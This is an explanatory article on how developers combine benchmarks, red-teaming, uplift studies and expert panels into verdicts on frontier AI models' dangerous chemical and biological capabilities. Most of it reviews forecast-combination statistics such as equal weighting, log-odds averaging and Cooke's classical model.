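# Combining different kinds of evidence about an AI model's dangerous capabilities

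## The evidence behind a verdict, and why it conflicts

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, usually test a new model for dangerous capabilities before they release it, to learn whether it could help someone cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Testing produces very different kinds of evidence, or *signals*: scores on sets of questions, reports from specialists who tried to get dangerous help out of the model, trials that compare people working with and without it, and experts' estimates of the risk. Someone then has to turn these signals into a *verdict* that the model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability, that it has not, or that nobody can show that it has not.

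The different kinds of evidence often conflict, and the field has no agreed way to combine them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry overview of capability tests, covers test design at length but gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes worrying enough to call for more safeguards.

### Capability thresholds

This line is a *capability threshold*, a described level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards when a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve safety policies that AI companies had published. Most are written in words rather than numbers, although Magic and xAI rely more heavily on benchmark figures. Regulators now expect thresholds too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers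 to publish how they define and assess them, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for "measurable" risk tiers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how much such a sentence can contain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. It calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in the test reports it publishes with its models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new agent from end to end, when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes add that "a small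 number" means something like hundreds, that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, that "otherwise" means in a world with only the AI models of 2023, and that the weapon's potential consequences must be on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

For a CB-1 model, Anthropic plans filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, a constant search for ways around the filters, and security controls. For CB-2, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover more uses, along with advice to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. OpenAI has a comparable pair of levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards for any model that reaches High. If a developer misses that a model has reached one of these levels, it may release a dangerous model with weak protections. Wrongly deciding that a model has reached one may lead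 to filters that block biologists doing ordinary work.

Some recent verdicts have been close. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in one model, and Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". These judgments are difficult partly because a threshold describes what people could do in the world. No company can test that directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon and counting how many succeed, so all the evidence is indirect.

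### Four kinds of signal

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, scored automatically or against a rubric. The result is usually the percentage of correct answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes two of the best-known biology benchmarks. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. VCT has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, on practical virology lab know-how. Once the questions exist, a developer can run them within days and repeat them on every new model.

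*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows why it is easy to read too much into high scores.

Frontier models reportedly score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), against roughly 22% for experts. Those figures do not show that a novice with the model could grow a virus. The questions isolate single tasks, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that such tests leave out obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials and specialized facilities. A strong score therefore tends to overstate the danger, while a weak one can understate it because the model may have refused to answer or the testers may have prompted it badly. Some developers keep versions of their models with fewer safety restrictions for *capability elicitation*, the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test.

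Readers outside the company can judge a score only if they know how the company obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. The criteria include the exact model version, the elicitation techniques, the human baseline and the number of runs. Another is which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern. In a sample answer, an imaginary developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence against the capability, and anything higher as only minor evidence for it. Under STREAM, companies should also describe notable disagreements over what the results mean, but the standard has no rule for settling them. It grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing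 a poor test.

In *red-teaming*, experts probe the model for dangerous help and report what they obtained. They mostly produce written findings, sometimes with ratings, and their number depends on how many specialists the developer can recruit. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that assessments using both red-teaming and benchmarks take a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold. Red-teamers can follow up a vague answer or try another route, which a fixed question set does not allow. But Zhang points out that the results depend on who the testers are and what resources they have. If they miss a weakness, the model looks safer than it is. Red-teaming can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), this is common because exercises stop once harmful content appears, and reports rarely compare that content with what a motivated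 person could have done using ordinary web search. A red team can therefore prove that a model produces dangerous output without showing that the output makes anyone more capable.

An *uplift study* addresses that gap by comparing what people achieve with a model and without it. The result is a difference between groups in accuracy, plan quality or task success. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study run at Amazon with the firm Nemesys Insights, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Non-experts wrote attack plans. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on one day and revised with it on the next. Specialists who did not know which group had written a plan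 scored each stage for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales, and estimated its chance of success. Even within this one study, the evidence conflicted. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain.

Most uplift studies are smaller. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, which had just 15 red-team cells. Some had internet access alone and others also had a language model, and the trial found no statistically significant difference in the viability of their plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether a model called Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The result was not statistically significant, and the comparison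 does not show how much either model adds to a web search. The trial also included no laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a study that did include laboratory work, but it was also underpowered, meaning that it had too little data to detect a plausible effect reliably.

Much of this is because uplift studies are, in the Frontier Model Forum's words, "extremely resource intensive." The Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every release, so a developer that follows this advice may be relying on a result from an older model. The studies also differ in what they count as uplift. Zhang cites a trial in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search, but answering questions is very different from handling cultures. *Artificial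 intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and wet laboratories.

*Expert elicitation* means collecting probability estimates from experts by a set procedure. Despite the name, it is unrelated to capability elicitation. Typically an organiser writes a precise question, gives all panel members the same background material, collects their estimates separately and then combines them, sometimes after a round of discussion. Panels often have a dozen or a few dozen members, and the main resource they require is the members' time. The Frontier Model Forum mentions structured surveys of experts and forecasters as one way to estimate how a demonstrated capability changes the probability of harm. Unlike the other signals, a panel's answer is a probability, but it is also the furthest from direct observation of the model.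 Panel members may misread the test results, share a professional bias towards optimism or alarm, or answer slightly different questions if the wording is loose.

### Bias, variance and shared error

Suppose a developer could rerun one of these tests a hundred times, with new questions or participants each time. *Bias* is the distance between the average result and the truth. *Variance* is how much the results differ from one another. Collecting more data reduces variance but not bias, because every run repeats the same mistake.

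Benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions have fairly low variance, but they are biased because they measure a proxy, such as troubleshooting knowledge, rather than what the threshold describes. Uplift studies come closer, but in a group of ten novices one unusually gifted person can shift the average. These studies can also be biased in either direction. A study that supplies a laboratory and a clear goal removes obstacles a real attacker would face, while one that gives novices a few hours with the model may miss what they could do in months.

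*Error correlation* is the degree to which signals are wrong in the same direction at the same time. A developer might unknowingly test a version of the model that holds back on dangerous topics. The benchmark scores would then be low, the red team would get little from the model, and the uplift study would find no effect. An expert panel that read these three results would give a low estimate. All four signals would be reassuring because of the same undetected mistake. Shared methods can also correlate errors across studies. For example, Nemesys Insights took part in the Amazon study and wrote the scoring rubric for the Beam trial, so a flaw in how it grades plans could affect both.

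Two pieces of evidence can conflict even when both are accurate. A model could outscore virologists on written questions, yet a novice using it could still be unable to complete the laboratory work.

### One model, four numbers

In a hypothetical case, a developer has tested one model against a threshold like CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, and has expressed each piece of evidence as a probability that the model crosses that threshold.

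| Signal | Invented result | Probability that the model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---:|
| Benchmarks | The model answers 55% of virology troubleshooting questions correctly; specialists answer 25% | 0.85 |
| Red team | Eight biologists get accurate help with several steps but no complete plan | 0.40 |
| Expert panel | Twelve specialists and forecasters give a median estimate of 0.30 | 0.30 |
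| Uplift study | Twenty novices with the model do slightly better than twenty without it, a gap that chance could easily produce | 0.10 |

The numbers in the right-hand column depend on judgement. No calculation turns a score of 55% on a virology test into a 0.85 chance that the model crosses the threshold. Someone had to decide how closely the test resembles the danger, and a developer who agreed with STREAM's specimen answer that a high score is only minor evidence would have chosen a much lower number. The 0.10 for the uplift study rests on treating the lack of a clear effect as good evidence that the model gives little help. A statistician who thought forty novices too few to reveal a real effect might choose 0.25. Reporting the panel's median is also a choice, since the median doesn't show how far its members disagreed.

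Five answers are available to a developer holding these four numbers:

- *Equal weighting* combines the signals by a simple average.
- *Performance weighting* gives more weight to sources with a better measured record of accuracy, or, where no record exists, a developer may weight signals by how directly they bear on the threshold.
- The *any-alarm rule* treats the threshold as crossed if any one signal indicates that it is.
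- *Holistic judgement* leaves the verdict to people who weigh all the evidence without a fixed formula.
- A *causal model* breaks the path to harm into steps, assigns each signal to the step it informs, and works out the overall probability from the steps.

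## Averaging the signals equally

In the hypothetical case, equal weighting means averaging the four numbers, 0.85, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, which gives 0.41. The calculation leaves out anything the developer knows about the quality of the signals, so a trial with forty novices counts as much as a benchmark with hundreds of questions. Still, forecasters have tried for more than fifty years to improve on the simple average and have found it surprisingly hard.

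Equal weighting is appealing partly because a developer can announce it before any results come in, so nobody can later play down an awkward result by quietly reducing its weight.

Averaging also has a mathematical guarantee, which the Brier score can illustrate. Once the developer learns whether the model crossed the threshold, each probability's Brier score is its squared distance from 1 if the model crossed and from 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the model crossed, the four signals score 0.42 on average, while their mean scores 0.35. If it didn't, they score 0.25 on average and their mean scores 0.17. The gain is about 0.075 either way. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) proves that, for the Brier score and a family of related scores, the mean improves on the average score of its components by an amount that depends only on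 how much they disagree. Compared with picking one signal at random, averaging therefore helps most when the signals conflict badly.

The best single signal can still do far better than the mean. If the model did cross, the benchmark's 0.85 would score 0.02. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which signal will be best.

### When the average beats the better forecast

In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) worked out the best way to combine two forecasts of the same quantity. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that a combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

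Their method assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, so that the errors of each average out to zero. Let s₁ and s₂ be the typical sizes of the two errors (their standard deviations) and r the correlation between them. Put a weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second. The variance of the combined error is then

V = w²·s₁² + (1 − w)²·s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁·s₂

The first two terms come from each forecast's own error, and the third from the tendency of the two errors to move together. Plotted against w, V is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, which gives the best weight for the first forecast:

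w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

If the two forecasts have errors of the same size, the best weight for each is one half at any correlation below 1. Otherwise the more accurate forecast gets the larger weight. The table shows the case where s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 1.5, so the second forecast's typical error is 50% larger.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the better forecast | Error variance, best weight | Error variance, equal weights | Error variance, better forecast alone |
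|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.19 | 1.00 |

When the errors are uncorrelated, averaging the better forecast equally with a clearly worse one still cuts the error variance by about a fifth compared with using the better forecast alone, because the two often miss on opposite sides and their errors partly cancel. This advantage disappears at a correlation of 0.25. At 0.5, it is better to use the better forecast alone, provided one knows which it is. Even with uncorrelated errors, the equal average is less accurate than the better forecast alone once the worse forecast's typical error is more than about 1.73 times the better one's.

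In this example, the best weight on the second forecast becomes negative once the correlation exceeds two-thirds. More generally, *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that both weights stay between 0 and 1 only while the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. A negative weight makes sense when both forecasts tend to miss in the same direction and the second misses by more. A second forecast well above the first then suggests that both are too high, so the best estimate is lower than either.

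These comparisons with the better forecast assume that someone can tell which one it is. If the developer can't, and the correlation is 0.5, choosing one forecast at random gives an expected squared error of 1.63, compared with 1.19 for the average. Using a single forecast gives a lower expected error only if the developer is more than 85% sure that it is the better one. This is probably the best argument for equal weights in a capability assessment, where specialists can disagree about whether a red team or a small uplift study is more reliable.

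The assumption of unbiased forecasts is harder to defend there. Averaging offsets biases only when they run in opposite directions, as they would if the benchmark overstated the danger and a short uplift study understated it. If the model performed below its ability in every test, the average would be too low by roughly as much as the individual signals were.

### The forecast combination puzzle

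The best choice of w can never do worse than equal weights, because equal weights are one of the possible choices. But forecasters have to estimate the best weight from past errors, and the resulting combinations are often less accurate than a simple average. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*.

*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 works, on subjects ranging from rainfall and company earnings to psychiatric diagnosis and football results. In many of the studies, the simple average performed "best or almost best". One of them was a competition organised by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, in which a large variety of methods forecast 1,001 economic series. The organisers combined the methods in two ways. Both did well against the individual methods, and the simple average did better than the other combination. Clemen also cites research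 on human judges in which most of the improvement came from combining the first two or three, so a developer with only four signals may still have enough for averaging to help.

Stock and Watson (2004) named the puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They forecast economic growth in seven countries from quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on single predictors worked in one period or country and failed in another, and on average they did worse than a simple model that used only past growth. Combinations of these forecasts often did better than that model. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were those that adjusted least to each predictor's recent performance.

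A much larger competition, M4, used 100,000 series. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an equal-weight combination came third for the yearly series, and that the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts. But the competition's top three methods all learned from the whole collection of series, and the runner-up used machine learning to choose weights for nine forecasting methods based on 42 features of each series. So learned weights can beat equal ones, at least with tens of thousands of past outcomes to learn from. Even then the margin may be small. *The Simulacrum* (2026) reports that a neural network that produces a combined forecast directly beat an equal average of two simpler networks in only about 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

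Equal weighting does not always do well. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), which combines seasonal with shorter-range weather forecasts, fixed equal weights did worse than most of the alternatives in both simulations and real forecasts.

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, suspect that published studies make the simple average look better than it is. Researchers tend not to emphasize its failures, and they usually screen out poor forecasts first, which leaves a set of roughly equal quality. Without that screening, the average can be a bad choice. In one of their examples, one forecast comes from the correct model and the other is the historical average. However much data accumulates, averaging the two forecasts equally retains a quarter of the historical average's extra squared error, while the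 best combination puts all the weight on the correct model.

This objection matters for dangerous-capability tests because no one has screened them against real outcomes. A benchmark on which every recent model scores highly, dangerous or not, would be much like the useless forecast in that example, but equal weighting would count it as much as any other signal.

### Why estimated weights do badly

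The usual explanation of the puzzle is that forecasters have too little data to estimate good weights. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports this with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson. Claeskens and colleagues later supplied the theory. An estimated weight is partly random, because data from a different period would have produced a different weight. If that randomness is independent of the forecasts, it increases the error variance by the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. If forecasters estimate the weight from the same data as the forecasts, the combination can also be biased, even when neither forecast is. A fixed weight of one half avoids both problems.

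Using one half instead of the best weight also adds error, equal to the squared distance between the two weights multiplied by the same variance of the gap. So if an estimate of the best weight is right on average, equal weights are more accurate whenever the estimate's typical error is larger than the distance from the best weight to one half. For the two unrelated forecasts in the table, that distance is 0.19.

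Claeskens and colleagues tested the theory with a simulation modelled on one by Smith and Wallis. Each value in an artificial series depended on the two values before it, plus noise. One forecast used only the latest value, and the other used only the one before that. They estimated the best weight for combining the forecasts from 30 observations, and repeated the experiment a million times for each setting. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated weight gave an error variance 3 to 4% higher than equal weights. When their accuracy differed greatly, estimating the weight could cut the error variance by about 15%.

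They also tried a cruder weight that used each forecast's accuracy but ignored the correlation. It did only slightly worse than equal weights in the first situation and achieved nearly all of the gain in the second. The result supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. That advice is about what forecasters can estimate reliably from a short record, and the correlations themselves still matter, as the table shows.

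A rough calculation from standard regression theory, assuming unrelated and normally distributed errors, suggests that a forecaster with the two forecasts in the table would need about eight past cases before an estimated weight did better than one half. If s₂ were 1.1 instead of 1.5, the forecaster would need more than a hundred, because the best weight would be 0.55, which would do almost no better than one half. Even eight cases may be hard to collect, because each would have to be an earlier AI model for which the developer had the same two signals and also knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

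The cases would also have to resemble the present one. Wang and colleagues recommend the simple average when the relationship between forecasts and outcomes may have changed, because weights fitted to the old relationship can make the combined forecast less accurate. Developers keep changing their models, benchmarks and methods of eliciting capabilities, so even a good record could quickly go out of date.

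Not everyone accepts that estimation error explains the puzzle. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that it results largely from how forecasters build and compare combinations. Forecasters normally fit each model first and then choose the weights, and noise from the first step can easily hide the effect of the weights. In one of their simulations, the best weight was 0.25, far from the equal weight of 0.5. Even so, a standard statistical test detected the optimal combination's advantage less than half the time in all samples smaller than 1,000 observations. The many studies that found no significant improvement on the simple average may therefore just have been too small to detect one.

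Frazier and colleagues' remedy is to fit the models and the weights in a single step. They show that, except in trivial cases, this produces more accurate forecasts than equal weights, and they illustrate it with daily returns on the American stock market. Someone assessing dangerous capabilities can't do this, because a red-team report has no parameters to refit. But their finding about tests still applies. If tests on hundreds of known outcomes often fail to detect that weights of 0.25 and 0.75 are better than equal ones, a developer with a handful of past models is unlikely to be able to show that its own weights are an improvement, and would have to defend them by argument.

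### Equal weights on cues

Psychologists arrived at equal weights separately. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes considered how to combine several cues into one prediction, such as using test scores and earlier grades to predict how graduate students will do. The standard statistical method estimates a weight for each cue by regression. Dawes looked at a much simpler method, which puts the cues on a common scale, makes sure that a higher value always points towards the same outcome, and adds them up. These sums generally predicted outcomes better than experts who had looked at the same cues, and they often compared well with regression weights on new cases. Clemen credits Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth with a 1975 theoretical explanation of why equal weights do so well with both cues and forecasts. Part of the reason is that when useful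 cues tend to rise and fall together, quite different sets of weights rank people in almost the same order.

In some ways this is closer to the developer's situation than economic forecasting is. A benchmark score is a cue, and it becomes a forecast only when someone converts it into a probability, as in the hypothetical case. Dawes's method would let the developer add up standardised results without that conversion.

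But the sum would only rank models. It could suggest that a new model looks more dangerous than its predecessor, but not show whether either had crossed CB-1. To show that, the developer would need a cut-off, and the usual way to find one is to compare past scores with known outcomes. The method also depends on experts to choose the cues and to know whether a high value on each should raise or lower the sum. This is easy to know for exam grades but may not be for a capability test, because a low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

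### Mean, median or log-odds

Even with equal weights, there are several ways to average the signals. The mean of the four probabilities is 0.41. Their median, halfway between the two middle values, is 0.35. A third method averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The benchmark's 0.85, for example, corresponds to odds of about 5.7 to 1. The natural logarithms of the four odds are 1.73, −0.41, −0.85 and −2.20. Their average is −0.43, which converts back to a probability of 0.39.

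These answers are close, but a developer that requires safeguards at any probability above 0.40 would apply them if it used the mean and not if it used either of the others. The gap can also grow quickly when one signal changes.

| | Mean | Median | Average of log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original four signals | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Uplift study at 0.01 instead of 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
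| Benchmarks at 0.50 instead of 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The median depends on the order of the outer values but not on their size, which protects a verdict from one badly inflated number. For the same reason, an alarming result has no more effect than a mildly worrying one. The benchmark figure could rise to 0.99 and the median would stay at 0.35. Francis Galton favoured the median after studying 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a competition in 1906, where the middle guess came within nine pounds of the truth. Research gives little guidance on whether to prefer the mean or the median. Wang and colleagues cite studies in favour of each, and one that found no significant difference.

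When log-odds are averaged, by contrast, a probability close to 0 or 1 strongly affects the result. A probability of exactly 0 makes the combined probability 0 unless another signal is exactly 1. In the second row of the table, an analyst who reads too much into a small uplift study with no clear result lowers the combined probability by about a third. This method is safe only if the people who supply the probabilities are careful with extreme values.

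The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds also depends on how the developer wants to measure mistakes. Krüger explains that the mean is the most central summary of a set of probabilities under the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes much more severely, the most central summary for a yes-or-no question comes from averaging log-odds. A developer that regards a confident but false "safe" as the worst error might therefore prefer the logarithmic score, but that score favors averaging log-odds, the method most easily swayed by a confident "safe" among its inputs.

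All three methods can also be underconfident, giving a probability closer to the middle than the evidence justifies. Krüger proves this for the mean when the sources are realistic about their own uncertainty and disagree. An example with two sources that agree shows why. Suppose two teams start with a probability of 0.50 that a model is dangerous, study entirely separate evidence, and each arrive at 0.80. Each team's evidence makes danger four times as likely as safety. Together the evidence makes it sixteen times as likely, which gives a probability of 0.94. The mean, the median and the average of log-odds all still give 0.80.

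If the two teams had studied the same evidence, 0.80 would be the right answer. Averaging therefore suits several noisy readings of the same evidence better than it suits separate pieces of evidence that should accumulate. The four signals in the hypothetical case are a mixture, since the benchmark and the uplift study involve different observations, while the expert panel may only have read about both. Wang and colleagues note that averaging can still help when the individual sources are overconfident, which is a reasonable worry when people estimate the risk of something that has never happened.

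### What counts as one signal

The result of equal weighting depends on how someone chooses to divide the evidence into signals. Suppose the developer's benchmark result came from three question sets, covering virology troubleshooting, laboratory protocols and DNA sequences, and each on its own would justify a probability of 0.85. The developer could report them as three signals instead of one, which would leave six numbers to combine. Without any new evidence, the mean would rise from 0.41 to 0.56, the median from 0.35 to 0.63, and the average of log-odds from 0.39 to 0.57. All three results would now be above 0.5, meaning that the model more likely than not crosses the threshold.

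A developer could also lower the mean to 0.33 by treating the twelve members of the expert panel, whose estimates average 0.30, as twelve signals. Such skew can arise without bad faith. Benchmarks are much cheaper to run than uplift studies, so an assessment that counts every result separately will drift towards the benchmark results. Qian and colleagues found the same weakness in economic forecasting, where adding a redundant forecast can noticeably change how well the simple average performs.

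A developer could instead average within each kind of signal first, and then across kinds. The three question sets would together contribute a single 0.85, and the mean would return to 0.41. Forecasters sometimes use a similar approach. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Marco Aiolfi and Allan Timmermann that groups forecasts with similar past performance, averages within each group and then estimates weights for the groups. A developer without a record of past performance would have to group its signals by method.

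This works well for near-duplicates such as the three question sets, but other cases are less clear. The red team and the panel both consist of experts giving their opinions, so the developer could merge them into one kind, which makes the mean 0.43. It could just as reasonably merge the benchmarks with the red team, since both examine what the model produces and neither measures what novices achieve with it. The mean is then 0.34, so with a cut-off of 0.40 the two groupings lead to different verdicts.

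A developer can reduce the room for manipulation by fixing the groups before it sees any results and by publishing the answer under other plausible groupings. It still has to decide which groups to use. In the second grouping, the uplift study has a weight of one third and the benchmarks have one sixth. If someone prefers that grouping because a trial with real people is better evidence than a set of questions, they are already weighting signals by quality.

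## Weighting each signal by its record or directness

A developer that trusts some signals more than others can state this openly by giving them unequal weights, instead of building it into the choice of groups. It can base the weights on each signal's record of accuracy or on how directly the signal measures what the threshold describes.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of weighting experts by accuracy is the *classical model*, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Analysts have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels and to advise on the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Cooke (2016) describes the steps in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

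The organiser starts with *seed questions* about quantities from the experts' own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness, where experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives three figures, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

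These three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The *calibration score* measures how well the results fit this pattern. Let pᵢ be the expected share for interval i, sᵢ the share of true answers that actually fell there, and N the number of questions. The organiser calculates

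T = 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The organiser reads it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on calibration with ranges too wide to be useful, so the organiser also calculates an *information score*. For each question, the organiser finds the smallest range that contains all the experts' figures and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the fraction of this range that interval i covers, the expert's score on the question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), which is higher when the expert concentrates the probability in a small part of the range. The information score is the average of these scores over all questions.

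An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In the invented example below, three experts each answer ten seed questions. Their hits and misses split as evenly as possible between high and low.

| Expert | True answers outside the 5–95% range | Share of the scale that range covers | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 of 10 | 60% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 56.7% |
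| B | 4 of 10 | 20% | 0.10 | 1.15 | 42.5% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 20% | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.8% |

B and C are equally informative, but C's two extra misses cut the calibration score by a factor of more than fifty. Because calibration scores can differ this much, they usually affect the weights more than information does, and information mostly separates experts with similar calibration. B is overconfident but still gets a large weight because B's ranges are much narrower than A's.

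Finally, the organiser sets a cut-off and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below it. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove C, and one of 0.20 would leave only A. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions. The organiser chooses the cut-off that gives this forecast the highest product of calibration and information scores on the seed questions. Cooke includes a cut-off so that experts can maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

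### Does it beat equal weights?

In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke and Louis Goossens found that performance weights beat equal weights in 44. But they judged the combined forecasts by the product of calibration and information, which is also the basis for the performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this may have favored performance weights. They also used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them.

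Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether the advantage of performance weights would hold on new questions. Researchers can seldom check this on the quantities a study is about, since they turn to experts when nobody can observe those quantities, so they hold back some of the seed questions instead. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

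In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but objected to the method. Colson and Cooke later illustrated the objection with a coin to which one expert gives a 0.8 probability of heads and another gives 0.2. After five heads and five tails, both experts deserve the same weight, so their combined probability of tails is 0.5. If the tester removes one tail, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by four to one. The combined probability of tails drops to 0.32, and the tester scores that forecast on the missing tail. Removing any other toss has the same effect, so the test always shifts weight towards the expert who was wrong about the missing answer.

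Cooke preferred to set the weights using half the questions and test them on the other half. Performance weights won 20 of 26 such comparisons, though only 13 studies supplied these comparisons, two each. In *The effect of the number of seed variables*, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of the questions, and performance weights won in 45 of their 62 studies.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 33 newer studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the weights on 80% of the questions, to keep the weights close to those each study would really have used, and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the set. Splitting the questions this way reduces the tilt in the coin example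 but doesn't remove it, so these results may slightly understate the advantage of performance weights.

Other researchers have been less convinced. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those the standard software produces. Researchers also disagree about how to read an analysis by Flandoli and colleagues. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites it as evidence that equal weights do about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse, while Colson and Cooke count it in favor of performance weights.

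In the 49 studies, performance weights had a worse average calibration score on held-back questions than equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54). They won overall because their forecasts were much more concentrated. This is useful to an engineer who needs a narrow range for a quantity. It is less clearly useful to a developer who needs a single probability that a model has crossed a threshold, and who would suffer most from a confident mistake.

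Cooke and colleagues also compared errors in single best estimates. Simply averaging the experts' median estimates gave a typical error 1.46 times that of an equally weighted combination of their full distributions, and 1.65 times that of a performance-weighted one. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for their uncertainty, and errors were only about 13% larger with equal weighting than with performance weighting. Even 13% may overstate the benefit of performance weighting, because this comparison held back no questions to test the weights.

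Experts seem to differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to see how well the experts would score if they differed only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. But a short list of seed questions may not reliably identify the best expert. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the weights of seven experts ranged from 0 to 1, depending on which 13 of the questions were used to set them.

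Related seed questions make this worse. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains that one surprise can make even a well-calibrated expert miss several questions at once and look incompetent. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions used in three social-science studies were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones.

To use the classical model on its expert panel, a developer could ask the twelve members to predict results it has but hasn't shown them, such as the AI model's scores on new virology tests or the number of novices who finished a laboratory task. It would need questions about several AI models and kinds of test to avoid the problem Calleo describes. Even then, experts who are good at predicting test results might not be good at judging what an attacker could do.

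The method would also weight panel members only against one another. Weighting the panel against the benchmarks or the uplift study would again require past models whose true danger is known.

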